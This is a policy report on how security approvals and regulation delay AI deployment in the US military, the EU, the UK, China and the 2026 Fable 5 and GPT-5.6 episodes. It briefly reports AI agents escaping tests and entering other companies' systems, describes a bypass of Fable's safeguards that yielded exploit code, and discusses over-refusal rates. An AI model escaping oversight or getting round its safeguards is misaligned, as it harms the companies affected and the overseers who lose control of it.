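Software that has passed its tests still can't run on a government network without an authority to operate, which is an official's signed acceptance of the cybersecurity risk. The developer or the agency first documents how the system meets a set of security requirements, and assessors check that it does. Civilian agencies require this approval too, so it affects office chatbots as well as weapons software. A product may need another review when a second agency wants to use it, unless that agency accepts the first agency's review.

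Neither GAO nor the department appears to publish an average for how long this takes with AI. The best official indication is a memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. In its announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department promises to cut approval times for tested systems "from months to days or weeks".

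Waiting months is a particular problem for general-purpose AI. If an authority to operate took six months, the lead on Epoch AI's capability index would typically change three times before troops could use the model. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy set a goal of making the latest models available within 30 days of public release. The department has since signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

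Security approval can slow both the development and use of software. Under a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, programmers may not put non-public code into an AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on the department's systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* also reports that AI-written code must go through checks similar to those for human-written code. A team may have to wait for a coding assistant that its commercial rivals already use, though the rule protects sensitive code from leaking.

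The counter-drone memo is meant to shorten several reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that officials must reuse another service's approval documents and test results where they apply. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and officials will issue interim approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the department reissued the memo in November.

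If an official doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office. This is safer than allowing release by default, which the American AI Security Act would do. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. That may discourage careless refusals, but it may also pressure officials to approve systems they have doubts about.

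### Attempts to buy faster

The department has also tried to change how it buys weapons. Its Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 puts a single executive in charge of each group of related programmes and gives that executive more freedom to trade cost and performance for speed. GAO warned in July 2026 that the department had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim.

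On 30 September 2026, Hegseth signed a second memo creating Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the project will test a buying process that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together. But most of the money will stay with the military services, so a start-up will still need one of them to request the purchase of its system.

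The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill goes further by giving a similar command its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. The command could then move money to a promising prototype sooner, if Congress allowed it enough freedom. But it would also be testing weapons it wanted to field, which is the conflict of interest DOT&E was meant to guard against. According to Defense Daily, support in Congress for the new command looked weak in December, so the proposal may not become law.

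## Have rules in Europe, Britain and China delayed language models?

Neither the European Union nor Britain requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a language model. Even so, companies have launched some models there weeks or months after the American release and withheld others altogether. China requires official clearance, but only for services open to the public.

### Late and missing releases since 2018

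The most systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The study covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

These shares come to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The study reports 68 cases in all, so it seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers judged regulation to be the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine others, the main cause was something like a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

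Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text models. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, came out in December 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and UK the next month, according to Fortune (2025).

Most releases were on time. Across 375 releases in two markets, regulation was the main cause of a delay or non-release in about 7.5% of the 750 cases. This count gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. UK users never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, and EU users waited once, in 2024, when Anthropic launched the web app for Claude 3 Opus 71 days late.

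Even then, Anthropic gave European developers access through its programming interface on the same day as American ones. The delay therefore affected people who wanted to chat with the model more than companies that wanted to build products with it.

Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The combined EU rate for the other three must therefore be below 11%. Some of the difference may be because Meta wanted to train its models on Europeans' posts and photos from its social networks.

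Delays became less common. GovAI suggests that the companies built up their compliance departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, while regulators clarified how the law applied. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, though they limited several others, including Claude Mythos, to selected users. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw models, and the researchers thought that American security concerns might now limit European access more than regulation does.

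The weakest part of GovAI's study is its account of causes, which the researchers inferred from public sources and call tentative. A company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product isn't ready. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the AI Act as the law cited for an OpenAI delay, but the study found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. The study also did not go through formal peer review, and its data end before the EU could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

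The study can't show whether European rules slowed the building of models, because a company that has released a model in the United States has already built it. The App Association, a trade group, did ask companies about development. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reports that nearly 60% of small European tech companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones. The gap of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60%, because some American firms also blame regulation. But the companies were judging their own delays, and frontier developers may respond differently from small software firms.

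### How data protection law holds up a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. Developers train models on web pages that contain details about millions of people. They can't realistically ask all those people for consent, so most rely instead on "legitimate interests". To use this ground, a company must show that it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

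The GDPR rarely requires a company to get a regulator's approval before launching a product. But a regulator can order the company to stop using personal data and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company unsure of its legal position may therefore consult the regulator first and wait until the regulator seems satisfied, which in practice is close to needing a licence.

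On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some subscribers' payment details. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal ground for collecting so much personal data for training, had not properly informed people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no EU headquarters at the time, so no single national regulator was in charge of it and Italy could act alone.

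OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. In April, the authority set out its conditions, which included a clear notice about training, a way for people to object to it, and an age check. OpenAI changed its notices, forms and settings, and reopened the service on 28 April, four weeks after closing it. It did not have to retrain the model. The investigation continued until December 2024, when the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

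The suspension interrupted an existing service, and there is no sign that it slowed OpenAI's work on new models. Its effect on users seems to have faded quickly. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy started using tools that bypass such blocks.

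Google had a similar problem before it launched its Bard chatbot in the EU. It planned to launch in June 2023, but the Irish Data Protection Commission had not received the documents it wanted, according to Gizmodo's *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns*. The Irish regulator supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It did not formally refuse anything, but it influenced both the launch date and the product. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about a month late. Akin Gump (2023), a law firm, reports that Google first gave users more information and more control over their data, and agreed to send the regulator a review three months after launch.

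Meta's case took much longer. The company told European users that from 26 June 2024 it would train its AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, citing "legitimate interests" as its legal basis. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait. On 14 June, Meta paused the plan and said it could not yet launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe, because the assistant would be second-rate without local data.

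The Irish regulator then asked the board of EU data protection authorities how the law applied to AI models. The board answered in December 2024 that developers could rely on legitimate interests but had to justify doing so in each case. Meta launched a text version of the assistant in the EU in March 2025 and began training on European posts that May, 11 months later than planned. By then Meta had improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use and added measures to protect personal data.

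Meta also paused its training plans in Britain, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. It resumed them after about three months and launched the assistant there in October 2024, five months before the EU launch. Britain and the EU had similar rules, so the difference probably came from how regulators applied them. This fits GovAI's explanation that the EU rate was higher because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify it.

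Meta kept building models during the dispute. It released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 3.2 in September, though the Llama 3.2 licence did not let people and companies based in the EU use the versions that could process images. The dispute changed Meta's training data and delayed or prevented some European releases.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires no prior approval for general-purpose models, but their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, points out that the rules also apply to developers outside Europe that put a model on the EU market.

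Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that a developer can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, the developer of a model with systemic risk prepares a safety report for the European Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Act could still delay a release if testing and writing the report take longer than the developer's own preparations would have.

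Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models and requiring developers to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. When a journalist asked in September about OpenAI's runaway agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

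So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. On 6 November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

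It isn't clear whether the Act covers those incidents. It exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Under the official's view, the Commission could investigate a model that its developer hasn't put on sale, so the Act could affect development as well as release. The article adds that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

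### Delayed assistants in autumn 2026

There is no publicly known case of the AI Act delaying a model's release since August 2026. But several AI assistants, which are products built on models, did reach Europe late:

| Assistant | First launch | Availability in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | 8 September 2026 | Not yet open to consumers on 3 December |
| Apple's Siri AI | 14 September 2026 | Planned for Macs, withheld from iPhones |
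| OpenAI's dots | 29 September 2026 | Extended to the EU on 2 December |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | 21 October 2026, as a research preview | Not yet open to consumers on 3 December |

In Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, an antitrust think tank, attributed the late European launches to the EU's strict technology laws. The cause is easiest to identify for Apple, which planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU but not on iPhones or iPads, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. That split matches the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, rather than the AI Act, which doesn't distinguish between these devices. The Commission has applied the Digital Markets Act's obligations to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's.

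That law requires Apple to let rival services work with its devices. Apple says regulators want it to give competing assistants almost unlimited access to people's phones, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. According to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, Apple asked for an exemption of at least 18 months while it built a safer system, and the Commission refused. Regnier said nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only".

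Both accounts can be true. The law allows Siri AI but makes launching it less attractive to Apple by requiring the company to open its phones to competitors. Apple may be worried about security, losing an advantage over its rivals, or both. The delay therefore has a regulatory and a commercial cause, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributes.

The cause of the delay is less clear for dots, OpenAI's assistant. OpenAI extended it to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland on the same day, 64 days after its first launch (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI Dots*). Neither Britain nor Switzerland applies the AI Act, so that law alone probably doesn't explain the wait. All these countries have strict data protection laws, which could have delayed an assistant that reads people's email. OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller launch first, since dots were initially available only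 to subscribers on its more expensive plans.

Britain could see more delays if it adopted its own rules for frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that companies may leave the UK market if they have to meet requirements they don't already follow elsewhere. That risk would be much smaller if Britain copied duties these companies already meet in the EU.

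### The postponed rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff. A company that builds such a system on a language model would have to meet these duties even if the model's developer had already met its own. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that year. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and border control, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys.

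EU officials said the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. Keeping the old date could have left companies waiting to learn how to comply. Industry had also lobbied for softer rules, so the missing standards may not be the only reason for the postponement. The later date gives companies a reason to launch sooner, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

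The legislators also banned companies from selling or operating AI systems in the EU that create sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### How China's filing works

China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes ordinary chatbots. The usual steps are:

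1. The company tests its training data and the model's answers, then writes a security assessment.
2. It submits the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model. They can send the application back for changes.
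4. The central CAC reviews the application again and, if it is satisfied, gives the service a filing number.

An app that uses another company's filed model can usually go through a shorter local registration instead.

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 sets the minimum tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The main pass marks in the 2024 document are:

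| Material tested | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

Making a model more cautious can help it pass one of the last two tests but fail the other. Suppose a model refuses 290 of the 300 forbidden questions, or 96.7%, and also refuses 20 of the 300 permitted ones, or 6.7%. It passes the test on forbidden questions but fails the one on permitted questions. Its developer then has to adjust the model or its filters and test it again.

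The document lists 31 risks, including discrimination, privacy violations and false information. Its first category is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A model can therefore fail for political reasons even if it is technically safe, and passing is only weak evidence that it couldn't help with a cyberattack.

The measures set no deadline for the whole process. Chinese lawyers and filing consultants often estimate three to six months, but the CAC doesn't appear to publish an average. It reported 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 at the end of 2025, so it cleared more than one a day on average in 2025. These totals exclude failed and abandoned applications, so they don't show how often the process blocks a service.

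### Ernie Bot and Apple's AI features

Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and gave access to selected users. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later, after receiving official clearance. Several other Chinese developers opened their chatbots at about the same time, which suggests that they had also been waiting for clearance.

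Only some of those 168 days were time under review, because for most of the period Baidu was waiting for the government to finish the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. Baidu may also have needed some of the time to improve the chatbot, since its March presentation used recorded demonstrations. The wait delayed public release but did not stop Baidu from building successors. It announced a stronger model, Ernie 3.5, in June, before the public could use the chatbot freely, and Ernie 4.0 in October.

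Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024. In many countries the features can pass questions to ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China, so Apple needed a Chinese partner. The Chinese technology company Alibaba didn't confirm that it would work with Apple until February 2025. The delay from searching for a partner was partly commercial, although China's rules limited the choice.

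The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in June 2025 that the CAC was delaying the two companies' applications because of the trade war with the United States. The CAC did not confirm this. American officials objected to the partnership because they feared it would help Alibaba improve its AI. In September 2026, ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reported that Siri AI and other new Apple Intelligence features would not be available in China while Apple worked through regulatory requirements.

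The technical tests alone probably don't explain such a long wait, because Alibaba had already taken its own chatbot through the process and cleared it for public use in September 2023. The reported trade dispute, which better test results would not resolve, is a plausible reason for the extra delay.

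## How did the United States come to review models before release?

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models because of a government directive, and OpenAI had held back the public launch of its own at the government's request. This happened even though the United States has no filing system like China's, and President Trump expressly denied creating one in the order he signed on 2 June.

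### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company first limited the model to key partners "to secure the world's most critical software". Anthropic chose this restriction itself, but the announcement made officials reconsider how closely they should watch such models.

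The government already tested some models before release. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Tom's Hardware, the centre mainly checks whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The 5 May agreements came a day after news emerged that the administration was considering a mandatory review because of Mythos.

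The White House settled on a voluntary review. It seemed ready to sign an order in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes that draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed on 2 June. The review period did shrink at some point in the drafting, from the 90 days officials had considered to a maximum of 30, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. Ninety days is almost twice as long as a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

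The final text, White House Executive Order 14409, offers developers a 30-day review before trusted partners get a model. It also lets developers work with officials to choose those partners, which gives the government some influence over a model's first customers. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

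The order sets no time limit on the stage after the 30 days, when the model is available to partners but not to the public. A developer can legally end that stage whenever it likes, but if officials ask it to wait, the order gives them no deadline. Section 5(c) also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government.

Under Section 3(c), the framework does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order has no penalty for staying out. However, these lawyers warned that companies outside the framework might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. They advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, though officials had not yet designed the framework.

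### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

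Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past them. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the government. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting both models.

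The letter barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using the models without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm warned that businesses could lose a service even if they had not chosen Fable directly, because some software automatically switches to the newest model. Companies with only American staff also lost access.

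### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that a new rule would normally need. Officials had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

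Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter restricted people from every foreign country, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would help.

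It is also unclear whether a company exports a model by letting someone use it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. Giving a foreigner the model's weights, the numbers set during training, would probably count as an export. But people who use Fable over the internet only send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

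Commerce's past positions make it harder to call this a release. In 2016, it said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted that existing law covered such access.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working backwards from a finished program to the code its programmers wrote. Recovering code this way is also possible but laborious, and the rules don't treat giving someone the finished program as a deemed export.

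Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. He thought a ban on all foreign access would depend on the factual claim that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. One company sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. That did not settle whether access is an export, so developers can't rule out another such letter.

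### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that the government used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

Anthropic described the same technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, and the government's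 letter gave no technical details that outsiders could compare with them.

Some observers suspected a different motive, hostility to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Yet two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, so hostility can't be the whole explanation. It may help explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request.

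### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

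Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports Lutnick's statement that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models". Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. What happened to Fable may lead to closer review of its successors.

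After 19 days without the model, the public got it back with a safeguard against one technique. The safeguard, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes Fable less useful. CyberScoop expects it to make defensive security work even harder. Whether the safeguard justified the lost access and usefulness depends mostly on whose account of the bypass is right.

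The dispute led Anthropic to propose, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a common way to judge bypass techniques. Evaluators would score each technique on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. The proposal could make future decisions more predictable, but only if the government agrees to use it.

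The controls may have affected development as well as release. For two weeks, Anthropic's employees who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents could not legally use the company's newest models without a licence. Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might be the people needed to fix the problem. A longer ban could have slowed work on the successor and made foreign researchers less willing to join American companies. Nobody has published an estimate of how much work was lost in those two weeks.

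Restrictions could also make it harder for a developer to raise money, leaving it less to spend on its next model. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn thought investors might doubt that the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept restricting its models. However, a restriction of 19 days is probably too short to have had much effect by itself.

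### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 and its release plans before the launch. On 26 June, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch that day but changed course at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes both his message and the company's announcement.

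Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default. Limiting a model to selected companies for a month affects competition among its customers as well as among developers, because a software company on the list can improve its products while a rival waits.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The request therefore delayed general release by at least 12 days. OpenAI could keep using the model internally, so the delay probably slowed work on its successor very little.

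The table sets out the main restrictions on public or partner access between April and July:

| Model | Period | Days | Stated cause | Confidence that the government caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, limited to partners | From April | About two months until Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public | Advanced cyber capabilities | Low; Anthropic imposed the limit |
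| Claude Fable 5, withdrawn from all users | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | National security, after a reported bypass | High; Commerce and Anthropic both confirmed the controls |
| Claude Mythos 5, withdrawn from approved US organisations | 12 to 26 June | 14 | Same as Fable 5 | High; Commerce had to permit its return |
| GPT-5.6, limited to partners | 26 June to 8 July | At least 12 | Government request because of advanced capabilities | High; OpenAI had planned an open launch |

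Twelve days is about a quarter of the median lead on Epoch AI's index, and 19 days is almost 40% of it. These shares overstate the competitive damage if rivals had to wait too. If Anthropic and OpenAI were each other's closest rivals, Anthropic's net loss would be the difference, about seven days, or 14% of the median lead. This calculation is rough because customers who lose a service they already use may react differently from those waiting for a new one.

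All three government delays were shorter than the 30 days in the order, but none was the 30-day review it describes. One was a request to extend the partner stage, and the other two followed a legal order after release. A developer that planned for exactly 30 days would not have been prepared for either kind of delay.

### The August framework and the September accord

A White House official confirmed on 3 August, two days after the June order's deadline, that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of the framework's contents.

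In *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, Wang (2026) reports that the White House hadn't disclosed how it would measure models or when companies would begin using the framework. The White House still hadn't released the document in mid-October.

The outline in the order is therefore the best public guide to what the framework contains. Officials have some reason for secrecy, since a published cyber test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. They have less reason to keep the basic procedure secret, because the government could publish who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it without revealing the test questions. Publishing the procedure might also shorten reviews, as the FDA's guidelines seem to have done for medical devices.

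On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

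These terms rely on the companies and their auditors to do the checking. Two months after the framework, the administration had added a second voluntary arrangement with a different approach to oversight. By November it hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). AI companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them, according to the same article. An auditor who finds a problem may therefore be unable to delay a release.

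### A reviewer with $10 million a year

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget and at most a tenth of the cost that *Certified Safe* gave in 2024 for training one of the most capable models.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, has since also served as acting director.

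The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening without published results.

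A small staff can cause a long delay or a superficial review. Suppose one team needs 20 days to test a model properly, and three developers submit models on the same day. If the team tests the models one after another, the third developer waits 60 days. If the team must finish all three in 30 days, it can spend only 10 days on each, half the time it needs, which makes a passing result much less reliable.

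The framework's 30-day limit makes a superficial review more likely. Long delays are more likely when officials make an informal request with no deadline, as they did with GPT-5.6, because they can keep the developer waiting until they have time to examine its model.

Testing agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, takes more of this scarce staff time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

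CAISSI shares the work with the NSA, which runs part of the process and may have many more testers, though much of its work is secret. Anthropic has also promised to lend staff and computing power for government tests. This could shorten the queue, but it would make the reviewer depend on a company whose models it reviews. Even a bigger staff would miss some problems. Government testers helped examine Fable's safeguards before release, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past them.

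### Is it licensing?

The administration argues that the framework is voluntary. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and developers can decline to take part without penalty under the order. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 a week after the order without waiting for formal approval, which suggests that developers did not yet treat official consent as a condition of release.

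Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that once Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos, the framework became voluntary in name only, and that every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. Officials' language partly supports him. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls on Fable, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

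The release of GPT-5.6 closely fits the definition of de facto licensing. OpenAI was ready to launch and no statute required it to wait, yet it waited until officials agreed. Conner infers that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind, which is plausible because the request came only two weeks after the Commerce letter. But OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including its government contracts, and it has not said publicly that it feared a similar letter.

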